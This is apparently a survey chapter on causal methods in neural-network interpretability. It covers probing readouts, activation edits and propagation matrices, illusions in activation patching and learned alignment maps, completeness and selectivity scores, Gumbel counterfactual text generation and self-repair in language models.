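Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tried to separate what the network had learned from what the readout had learned by treating the whole experiment as a causal model. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million programs that move a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training example contained the first grid, the last grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions leading from one to the other, but none of the grids in between. They trained the readouts to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action.

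The rules of the grid world affect the readout's accuracy in three ways. They shape the text that trains the network, the labels that train the readout and the labels that score it. Only the first concerns what the network learned. Let A(T, L) be the accuracy when the training text follows rules T and the labels follow rules L. If M is the true set of rules and M′ an altered one, the network's contribution is

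A(M, M) − A(M′, M)

Measuring this requires training a second network under the altered rules. Jin and Rinard instead kept the network and changed the labels, which gives

A(M, M) − A(M, M′)

If A(M, M′) is at least A(M′, M), this difference can't exceed the network's contribution, so a positive difference shows that the network contributed something. The test also requires the altered world to be no harder to learn than the original, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which set of rules serves as the baseline.

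Their altered rules exchanged the meanings of three actions, so that "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They argue that this satisfies both conditions by symmetry. The symmetry is complete only when two actions swap meanings, but a version that swapped "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same results.

The training text shows the grid after 6 to 10 actions, but never after fewer or more. With the largest readout, accuracy was about 51% for states after 6 to 10 actions, 15 points higher than under the altered rules. For the other states, accuracy was about 58%, but only 7 points higher than under the altered rules. Judging by accuracy alone, one would wrongly conclude that the network contributed more for the other states.

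The result depends on which rules are altered. Swapping left and right turns produced a difference of about zero, probably because the robot's path usually became a mirror image and the labels stayed just as easy to read. Jin and Rinard also found faults in the baseline of their own 2023 study. One set of altered rules made the robot move on actions that had never moved it under the original rules, so accuracy could have fallen simply because the labels were harder to predict.

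The method works best in artificial worlds, where an experimenter can say what would have happened under other rules. It provides evidence that the network represents intermediate states, but a state tracker could represent them too. More recent studies have tended to use simpler baselines and then edit the activations. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) did this with six language models at eight stages of training. Linear readouts were almost perfect from the earliest stage. But adding the readout's direction to the activations had no measurable effect on the answer, compared with random edits of the same size, in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. The edit was simple and applied at a single layer, so the models may still use the variable in some other form.

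### Choosing the format of a variable

A readout can fail because the experimenter has described the variable in a way that doesn't match the network's encoding. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a clear case in two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A readout that tried to recover a whole number up to 2,000 was right less than 1% of the time. They then fitted a separate readout for each digit t, which had to predict the point

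(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

on a circle. Together these readouts recovered every digit of the number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20%.

The better format also made edits more accurate. Levy and Geva changed one digit by 5 in Llama's activations, for example to turn 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with less than 1% for an edit that treated the number as a position on a line. Most digit edits still missed the intended number, so the model may also store the number in other ways.

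Dividing a variable too finely can also hide it. In one version of Rayworld, a linear readout of continuous positions and velocities had a skill of 0.91. When Brodjian and colleagues divided the discs' appearance into 3,736 categories, the skill on the same network fell to 0.26. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, which counts a near miss as an error. The choice of description matters in a similar way in Othello, where discs can be described as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

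Even with the right format, an experimenter can miss a variable by testing the wrong part of the network. DreamerV3, a network that learns to act by predicting what will happen next, computes a probability distribution over internal states and draws a sample from it. Vakalis could reliably read the task variable from the numbers that define the distribution, but not from the sample, the most likely state or the network's recurrent memory.

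Experimenters should choose the format and layer on separate data and give every baseline the same choice. If no format works, they should conclude only that these readouts did not find the variable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled a system's state with an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear readouts did poorly, but nonlinear ones still recovered the state perfectly.

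## Editing a represented cause and reading off its effects

A readout can show that a network represents pressure, but not that it represents what pressure does. To test that, an experimenter changes the represented pressure and looks at what else changes:

1. Run the network on a simulated history and record the readouts of all the variables and the output.
2. Run it again on the same history, but change the represented value of one variable at a chosen layer and moment.
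3. Let the run continue without further changes, and record the same readouts and output after the edit.
4. Set the same variable to the same value in the simulator, starting from the same state.
5. Compare the changes in the network with those in the simulator.

### The propagation matrix

Repeating this for every variable gives a matrix with a row for each edited variable and a column for each variable that might respond. Cells for downstream effects should match the changes in the simulator, and cells for causes or unrelated variables should be zero.

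The table below is the matrix for the barometer world. The number before each slash is the correct rise in probability, and the number after it is the rise an observational model would give.

| Variable changed | Low pressure | Low reading | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, normal to low | – | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Reading, high to low | 0 / 0.75 | – | 0 / 0.52 |
| Storm, absent to present | 0 / 0.69 | 0 / 0.55 | – |

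For example, low pressure has a probability of 0.77 given a storm and 0.09 given no storm, so an observational model raises the probability of low pressure by 0.69 when the storm variable changes from no storm to storm. A real intervention on the storm would not change the pressure.

The pressure row is the same under both explanations because nothing in this world causes pressure, so observing it and setting it have the same consequences. Editing only pressure therefore can't rule out an observational model. The two explanations differ only in the four cells that should be zero.

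The asymmetry test compares opposite cells of the matrix. Editing pressure should raise the probability of a low reading by 0.80, but editing the reading should not change pressure. In an observational model, both edits have large effects.

An asymmetry between the effects of two edits is not enough to show which variable the network represents as the cause, because activations only affect later activations. In the small forecaster, editing the represented reading changes the represented pressure, but editing the pressure does not change the reading, even though pressure causes the reading in the environment. The lack of an effect is evidence only if the edit could have reached the activations where the experimenter measures the other variable.

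The correct matrix can also change with time. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited the velocity of one of two simulated discs. They distinguished the edited velocity from quantities that change with it immediately, such as the discs' relative velocity, and from later consequences, such as the time of a collision. The other disc's velocity should stay the same until the discs collide but may change afterwards, so the simulator has to supply a separate matrix for each time step.

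An edit can also insert the effect along with the cause. A common method subtracts the average activations on normal days from the average on low-pressure days, then adds the difference to the activations being edited. But most low-pressure days also have low barometer readings, so the difference encodes a low reading too. Editing pressure would then appear to have the right effect on the reading even if the network had no link between them.

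*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) guards against this in transformers that track several interacting hidden factors. Before changing the represented belief about one factor, it removes any part of the edit that lies along directions encoding the others. It then compares the output with exact predictions for no change, for a change in this factor only, and for an unrelated sequence. The edit is at the last layer, so the experiment tests how the network combines its beliefs into an output, but not whether changing one belief changes another. To test that, an experimenter can edit an earlier layer and read the other variables both there and in later layers. They should be unchanged at the edited layer and show the effects only in later ones.

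### Seeing and doing

Suppose the network has received a high reading and an experimenter changes the represented reading to low. There are three reasonable forecasts.

| Storm forecast | Represented probability of low pressure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.79 | The low reading counts as an observation |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | The low reading counts as forced, and the real reading no longer counts as evidence |
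| 0.13 | 0.05 | The low reading counts as forced and the real one still counts as evidence, or the edit did nothing |

The edit is ambiguous because it only replaces some numbers with others, without specifying whether air pressure or a hand moved the needle. A forecast of 0.66 is correct for an observed low reading. If every reading in training arose naturally, the network has had no opportunity to learn what a reading set by hand implies.

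The correct answer about forcing the needle depends on the starting state. It is 0.31 if someone forces the needle before anyone has looked at it. If someone sees a high reading and then pushes the needle down, the answer is 0.13, because the high reading is still evidence of normal pressure. Unfortunately, 0.13 is also the forecast without any edit.

Adding another variable, such as an alarm that sounds whenever the weather station's needle is low, resolves this. A successful edit that sets the needle to low should then turn on the represented alarm while leaving the storm forecast at 0.13. More generally, each edited variable should have at least one known effect in the test world, so that an edit with no effects isn't mistaken for a successful one.

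The training language can also distinguish observed values from values set from outside, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte did by using a different token for each. With a barometer version of this language, an experimenter could present a high reading after each token and edit the network's representation of it to low. The forecast should then be 0.66 after the observation token and 0.31 after the intervention token. If it is 0.66 both times, the network is using an observational model, at least for edits at that layer.

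Without such a marker, the result may depend on where the experimenter edits the network. Suppose a network first infers the pressure from the reading and then predicts what happens next. Editing the reading before the inference changes the inferred pressure, as an observation would, while editing it afterwards leaves the inferred pressure unchanged, as an intervention would. The same network can therefore produce both results, so an experimenter should test both positions before drawing a conclusion.

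Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied a world with the same causal graph as the barometer example, in which one cause has two effects, in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on shuffled triples of symbols standing for the cause and its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context.

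After a network had received one effect, they shifted its activations along a direction that encodes its belief about the cause. They then read the predictions for the cause and for the other effect. Bayes' rule requires

2P(effect) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(cause) − 1)

For example, if p = 0.8 and the cause has probability 0.9, the effect should have probability 0.74. The networks' predictions followed this relation closely across the range of edits.

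Even so, Mohammadpour and Franke say their set-up can't recover the cause's precise causal role. The training data would look the same if one effect caused the "cause", which then caused the other effect. In either case, editing the middle variable changes the prediction for the remaining variable. Forcing the variable at the start of the chain would distinguish the two structures, but the training data contain no such interventions. The experiment is good evidence that the networks use a belief about the middle variable, but it doesn't show that they encode the direction of causation.

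### Why an edit may not spread

A network can predict the effects of pressure correctly and still fail to respond to an edit of its represented pressure.

A network may compute a cause and its effects in parallel, which is one reason that editing the represented cause can leave the predicted effects unchanged. Suppose a network receives both a barometer reading and a direct measurement of pressure. One branch uses these inputs to compute a pressure variable, and another uses them to forecast storms. If someone lowers the real pressure, the measurement changes and both branches respond correctly. But editing the pressure variable doesn't change the forecast, because the forecasting branch doesn't use that variable.

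An edit may also come too late, after the network has already computed the effect, or too early. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) studies how example sentences influence a language model's choice between forms such as "gave the boy a book" and "gave a book to the boy". Changing a represented variable at layer 10 was too early and had almost no effect on the choice, although readouts could already recover the form of the example sentence. The same kind of edit at layer 15 had a clear effect.

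The direction of the edit may also be wrong. Xun, whose edits mostly had no effect, deliberately used a simple push along the readout's direction at one place in the network. This made the results comparable across models, but a failed edit shows only that a direction that works for reading doesn't work for writing. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair.

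Liu and Chen narrow down the cause of a failure by trying stronger changes before weaker ones:

- **Ordinary input.** They feed the altered state to the network as an observation. If the predictions are wrong, the network can't predict the effects of the change, and there is no point in trying an edit.
- **Full replacement.** They copy the complete internal state from that run into the unaltered run. If this fails, there is a fault in how they insert activations.
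- **The small edit.** If only this fails, the edit has missed part of what the network needs.

### Supplying a state or supplying the answer

An edit can also produce the right output by pushing the network towards that output, without changing the represented state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) presents a test to distinguish such edits from those that do change the represented state.

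Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a tally of the moves, but one hidden bit depends on their order. They flipped this bit in the activations at the point where the model had written it, leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses the edited bit as part of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited state.

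The experiment used two sets of rules for how moves combine, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8. When the original and edited states led to different next bits, the model predicted the edited state's bit in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8. Random edits with the same number of dimensions produced that bit in about 2% of cases.

Two controls tested whether the edit had just inserted the answer. In one, the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, and the prediction usually changed to match the new move. In the other, they copied activations from a real run in which the next bit differed from the one the current move required. For Q8, the model's predictions matched the current move in 80% of cases and the copied run in 20%.

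They also tried a standard steering method, which adds an average direction associated with a task. It produced the target next state in 64% of new Q8 cases, not far below the state edit. But at most 13% of the steering edit's squared length lay in the directions that the state edit used. Shih and colleagues note that later layers might still convert the steering edit into a change of state, and the outputs alone can't show whether this happens. For the state edit, the controls with different moves give direct evidence that it changed what the model computed from.

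This is evidence against a pure state tracker, since the model applied an update rule to a state the researchers supplied. However, the fine-tuning had explicitly taught it to write every intermediate state, so a model without that training might not have a state that is so easy to edit.

### Changing a value and changing a mechanism

A value edit changes the value a variable takes in one situation, such as today's pressure. A mechanism edit changes the rule that links variables, such as how likely a storm is when pressure is low. In a structural causal model, a value edit corresponds to replacing a variable's equation with a constant, and a mechanism edit to replacing it with a different equation.

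Suppose an experimenter lowers the represented probability of a storm under low pressure from 0.8 to 0.4. The forecast should then fall from 0.31 to 0.19 when nobody looks at the barometer, and from 0.66 to 0.34 after someone sees a low reading. With normal pressure, it should stay at 0.10. The edit should not change how strongly a low reading indicates low pressure. The experimenter can therefore test a single mechanism edit on many inputs.

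Editing a represented cause is only possible if the network represents the rule in its activations. If the network has only seen one world, the rules never change, so training can build them into the weights. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had to handle 59,049 different worlds, so it needed to represent which rules applied to the current input.

Each world has four variables with equations of the form

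V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i

where the sum runs over the earlier variables and U_j is a small amount of noise. There are ten weights, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If w_ij is zero for two different variables, there is no arrow from V_i to V_j.

Four letters identify each world. The letters are arbitrary, so the network has to learn what they stand for from the training text, which includes interventional samples and worked counterfactual answers.

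The network did no worse on the 1,000 worlds for which it had seen only samples. Its mean error on counterfactual questions was 0.016 for these worlds and 0.017 for the others.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then fitted linear readouts to predict the ten weights from the activations at the last letter of the world's name. The table gives the readouts' accuracy on 1,000 held-out worlds. Chance accuracy is 33%.

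| Layer | w11 | w12 | w23 | w44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 32% | 34% |
| 3 | 49% | 40% | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 95% | 60% | 58% | 42% |
| 7 | 100% | 76% | 77% | 50% |
| 12 | 96% | 72% | 67% | 46% |

Apart from w11, no weight exceeded 77% at any layer. But the network could hardly answer so accurately without information about all ten weights, so it probably encodes some of them nonlinearly or computes them at later positions in the text.

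For the mechanism edit, they chose a question in which V1 and V4 had observed values and V3 was set from outside. They adjusted the activations at layer 3 by gradient descent until the readout for w12 changed from 0 to 1, which corresponds to adding an arrow from V1 to V2. The network's predictions then matched the values calculated from the altered equations. The example also tests two variables that should stay the same, V1 because it comes before the change and V3 because it is fixed from outside.

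A single example can't show how reliably such edits work. In a thread about the research, Butkus (2025) mentions more quantitative results in the full paper. The choice of layer 3 is also surprising, because the readout for w12 at that layer was right for only 40% of new worlds. Perhaps the edit worked because the layer encodes the weight in a form that the readout captures only partly. A systematic test would change each weight in many worlds, ask several questions about each, and compare the errors with those after random edits of the same size.

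The result is still notable because editing the network's representation of a causal link changed its predictions in the same way that changing the link in the world would. The result doesn't show that the network could handle an unfamiliar mechanism, because every combination of the ten weights belongs to one of the 59,049 worlds in the training text.

### One edit followed by twelve steps

Liu and Chen tested whether a network would carry an edit forward over a longer period. They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, to predict the motion of two colliding discs. Eight numbers describe the discs' positions and velocities, while the internal state consists of 192 numbers.

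To build the edit, they took 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in one component of one disc's velocity at a given moment. They subtracted the network's internal states within each pair and found the main directions of these differences. They then fitted a linear formula that converts the discs' current state and the desired velocity change into an edit along those directions. At test time, the formula did not use the internal state that the edit was meant to reproduce. They applied the edit once, and the network then predicted the next twelve steps without any new observations.

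Edits along one or two directions failed, but edits along four passed. Liu and Chen then kept the procedure unchanged and trained three new networks. A run counted as successful only if it met criteria for the edited velocity, related quantities such as relative velocity, the later path, the variables that should not change and the laws of motion. Each network had to succeed in at least 80% of runs without a collision and at least 80% of runs with one.

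| Fresh network | Without a collision | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three networks passed, which met the standard set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed on none of them.

Interpreting the success rates requires that comparison because the tolerances were wide. When there was no collision, the criterion allowed the edited velocity to be off by up to about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and direction. The edits were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, so an unedited network could meet this criterion for the two smaller sizes.

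The four directions don't contain the network's whole representation of the discs. Liu and Chen estimate that after one step, less than 3% of the edit's effect remained within them, and the network's own computation had spread the rest through its internal state. Although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one component of a disc's velocity, it also worked when they changed both components at once, with a typical success rate of 90%.

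Half of the training runs included the same kind of interventions as the test, sudden changes in velocity. Liu and Chen also trained networks without such runs. When they fed changes in both velocity components through the ordinary input, these networks still had a typical success rate of 88%. They did not test the four-direction edit on these networks.

The test also can't show whether the network encodes what interventions do or only what usually follows each state. If the positions and velocities of both discs are known, the future is the same whether a disc got its velocity naturally or someone set it, so either kind of model would make the right predictions. Telling them apart would require an environment with a hidden common cause.

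Edits to a disc's position failed for a different reason. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The edited networks met the criterion for the later path, but so did networks with no edits or random edits. The edits also failed the control that targeted the wrong disc.

The shifts may have been too small for the criterion. In a run without a collision, ignoring a shift of 0.20 would produce an error of about 0.12 on the scale used for the path, which is below the limit of 0.29 for velocity edits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the networks represent position in an editable form. An experimenter can avoid this problem by checking beforehand that an unedited run fails the criterion.

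### How long an edit lasts

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well edits persist in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three networks that predict video, on three simulated tasks each. After a network had made several predictions by itself, they edited its activations once and let it continue for eight more steps. They compared this run with an unedited one that had the same actions and random noise.

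The strongest edit replaced the network's activations with those it computes from the real observation. In one case, where STORM predicted the terrain of a video game, this edit raised accuracy on the current frame from 72.2% to 96.4%, a gain of 24 percentage points. Eight steps later, the gain had shrunk to 9 points (70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it).

This edit improved the later predictions on average in all nine combinations of network and task, but the benefit declined over time in five of them. Edits made without the real observation did much worse. One of these adapted Liu and Chen's method, and its average gain over the eight steps ranged from −0.10 to 1.09 percentage points, compared with 0.92 to 10.76 points for the strongest edit. Liu and Chen's result may therefore depend on their simple world and on training that included the edited changes.

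Part of the problem was that the methods did not generalise. Yao and colleagues tested ten of them in each of the nine combinations. In 68 of the 90 cases, the gain was smaller on the test data than on the data used to choose the settings, and in 25 of those a benefit became a harm. Training one method to improve the next four predictions, instead of the current one, raised its sustained gain in five of the nine combinations.

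These edits correct mistakes, so they bring the network closer to what really happened instead of setting a variable to a new value. They test whether a change lasts, which is necessary for predicting later effects, but not whether the network has the right causal links. A fading effect isn't always an error. For example, friction gradually removes the effect of pushing a swinging pendulum. The edit should fade at the same rate as the intervention's effect in the simulator.

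Yao and colleagues also traced how the networks carry an edit forward, by restoring one part of the state to its unedited value and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. The effect lasted mainly through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3 and mainly through the newest generated frame in DIAMOND, which receives that frame as input for its next prediction. An edit in DIAMOND can therefore influence later steps only by changing the generated frame, so the network can't carry forward an edit to a variable that doesn't affect the frame, such as the mass of an object at rest.

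## Ways an edit can succeed or fail for the wrong reason

Many experimenters find their edits by optimisation. Liu and Chen fitted a formula to pairs of runs, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte used gradient descent to reach the readout they wanted. Such a search may find an edit that has the right effect through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Other edits change the right variable but fail because the rest of the network cancels the change.

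### Dormant pathways

In activation patching, an experimenter copies activations from one run into another. If some part of the activations encodes pressure, copying that part from a low-pressure run should make the network behave as if pressure were low. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can have the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use the part that was copied.

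Their smallest example has one input, x, and three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally.

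1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (4, 0, 4). The component of this difference along v is 4/√2.
2. Adding 4/√2 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This is the correct output for x = 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference in the disconnected unit has switched on the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it should predict "Mary". It uses the order of the names to do this. The researchers trained one direction to reverse this order signal in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer, and another to reverse it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's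 preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch copies | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected from the output. With so many disconnected dimensions, a search can easily find a useful mixture. The search found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend editing the residual stream instead, because everything computed earlier at that position has to pass through it.

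In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part can also make a sound direction fail. In the three-unit network, the sound direction is the third unit. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

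The 20% depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again. But the dormant-pathway direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without, so neither version of the test singles out the third unit. This is partly because the example is so small that its output is a single number. Only one hidden direction affects that number, and both directions reduce to it. In GPT-2, more than one hidden direction affects the output, and the test gave very different results at the two sites.

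The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. The feed-forward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so it matters that patching one of them removes almost half of the preference. On either view, the patch is not evidence that the layer normally carries the order of the names.

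### Edits trained for a large effect

Learned edits often change the output more than a whole-state patch does, which copies all the activations at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace most of this excess to the training objective. They use the whole-state patch as a reference because it involves no training and transfers whatever the network computed at that site.

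Patching part of a change in activations can have a larger effect than patching the whole change if the rest has the opposite effect on the output. Suppose that changing the input moves two activations by (1, 0), and the output is their sum. Patching both activations raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction 22.5° from the first axis moves the activations by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. The perpendicular part of the patch would lower it by 0.207. The larger effect comes from moving the second activation, which the change in input does not move.

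Tanyel and Ayvaz trained such directions in fourteen language models, at the last internal state before the output. With the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the target answer, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, the two effects differed by a median of 3.0%. Inside six smaller models, directions trained with the usual objective had significantly larger effects than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

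In one example, a model judges a movie review. Copying all the activations at the review's verb in layer 10 produced about 0.1 of the full effect of changing the review, while copying only the learned direction produced 0.86. Holding the later attention patterns at their unedited values removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the direction had worked mainly by changing how much later layers attended to different words.

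Some of the sentence pairs changed both the subject noun and whether it was singular or plural. The change of noun could in principle explain the excess by cancelling part of the whole-state effect. But the excess was about the same in pairs that changed only whether the noun was singular or plural.

One proposed check is to report the effect of a learned edit as a multiple of the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. If patching the whole state has no clear effect, the learned edit's effect is not evidence that the network uses the site. The check also includes patching the site together with another part of the same layer, in case a variable is spread over both.

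The check can miss a dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, for example, the misleading patch and the whole-state patch both give 5. The check also doesn't test whether an edit changes only the intended variable. A whole-state patch from a low-pressure day copies the low barometer reading as well as the low pressure.

The choice of training target matters especially for a propagation matrix. If an experimenter trains an edit of pressure until the storm forecast matches the simulator, the match is not evidence that the network links pressure to storms. The experimenter should instead fit the edit using only the edited variable, then measure effects that were not used in the fitting.

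### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Some experimenters test a whole hypothesised causal model at once. They learn an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable in the model. They then swap a variable's coordinates between two runs, convert back to activations and let the network continue. They score the hypothesis by how often the network's output matches the model's prediction.

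If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect score means very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a map with a perfect score exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The map can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute what the hypothesised algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to ones that make the network produce that output. The test therefore gives no information about the network, because the causal model is in the map.

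Experiments show that such maps can also be learned, even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentences about two people that Makelov and colleagues used. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps scored 100% for models of every size with random, untrained weights.

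Three restrictions make the test informative again:

- **Linear maps.** In the 410-million-parameter model, the score of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. A linear map still sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.
- **New cases.** The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their scores were low when the test names had not occurred in training. A test set should therefore contain new values of the variables as well as new combinations.
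- **Untrained networks.** An untrained copy provides a baseline for the map, as it does for a readout.

A linear map may miss a variable the network encodes nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports examples of such variables in small recurrent networks, but no known examples in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. An experimenter can at least report scores for several levels of complexity and compare each with the untrained network's score.

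### Edits outside the natural range

An edited activation may be unlike any that the network computes from real inputs, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer's output normally differed only slightly between the two name orders. After Makelov and colleagues applied their patch, the difference was large and in the opposite direction.

Checking only the length of an activation vector can miss this. In the three-unit network, natural activations always have the form (x, 0, x). The patched state (3, 2, 1) has a length of 3.7, which is between the lengths of the two original states (1.4 and 7.1), but it is 2.4 away from the nearest natural state. An experimenter should compare edited activations with natural ones in every direction, including directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

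However, a large distance does not prove that an edit is faulty. Patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is even further from the nearest natural state, at a distance of 2.8. The first and third units normally hold the same value, so changing either one alone creates an unnatural combination. Grant and colleagues, whose 2026 work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, distinguish between harmless departures and ones that activate hidden pathways.

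The best comparison is with activations from a real input that has the intended value. This comparison isn't possible for unreachable states, because no input history produces them.

### Incomplete edits and unwanted changes

An edit can also change the target variable too little or other variables too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with readouts that they fit separately from the edits. The scores use total variation distance, d, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

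completeness = 1 − d(target variable after the edit, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − d(other variable after the edit, other variable before it) / m

Here m is the largest possible change. This selectivity differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a readout's accuracy on real and random labels.

For example, suppose an edit should set the pressure to low, and afterwards the readout gives low pressure a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability of an unrelated variable rises by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5, out of a possible change of 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7 = 0.71. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, here 0.80, so that an edit that changes nothing does not score well just because it is perfectly selective.

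The study tested six methods on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The edits changed whether BERT represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. The other variable was whether a different noun just before the missing verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", was singular or plural. The table gives three of the results for the final layer.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Combined |
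|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: moves activations across the boundary of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follows the gradient of a nonlinear readout | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The nonlinear methods scored higher in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored higher in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores and reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model.

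INLP may have low completeness because it tries to erase a variable. Erasing grammatical number would leave a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which doesn't occur in real sentences. Setting a variable to another value, such as changing singular to plural, is therefore usually a better test than erasing it.

If singular subjects usually occur near other singular nouns in the training data, a readout for the grammatical number of one noun may partly rely on the number of the other, and a precise edit will look unselective. Canby and colleagues therefore chose examples in which the two variables were independent.

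A causal test should not lower an edit's selectivity score for causing changes that the real intervention would also cause. In layers after the edited one, the score should therefore include only variables that the real intervention would leave unchanged.

### Side effects in generated text

Readouts can detect unwanted changes only in variables that the experimenter thought to measure. If the network generates text, comparing whole passages with and without the edit may reveal other unwanted changes. But language models generate words partly at random, so two passages will differ even if the edit does nothing.

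*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using the same random numbers with and without the edit. One way to choose the next word is to add a random number to each word's score and take the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each word is chosen with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Suppose "door" has a score of 2.0 and "window" 1.6, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model writes "window". With the same random numbers, an edit changes the word only if it changes the scores enough to give a different word the highest total.

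The method first draws random numbers that would have produced an existing passage, then generates the passage again from those numbers with the edited model. The result is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and found that common kinds of edit had considerable side effects. For example, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations.

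The counterfactual text depends on how the model is assumed to use randomness. Two sampling procedures can match on every word's probability and still produce different counterfactual passages. This is an example of the gap between interventions and counterfactuals in the causal hierarchy theorem. Comparing the original and counterfactual texts is still useful for finding side effects if the experimenter uses the same procedure throughout.

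### Self-repair

A sound edit can have little effect because later layers compensate for it. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer in a language model and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. In GPT-2, researchers have found backup attention heads that do a similar job to the heads that normally copy the correct name.

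Suppose one component adds 2.0 to the score for a storm and a backup adds 0.3. If an edit removes the first contribution and the backup's rises to 1.8 in response, the total falls only from 2.3 to 1.8. An experimenter who looks only at the output might get a false negative, concluding that the first component hardly matters.

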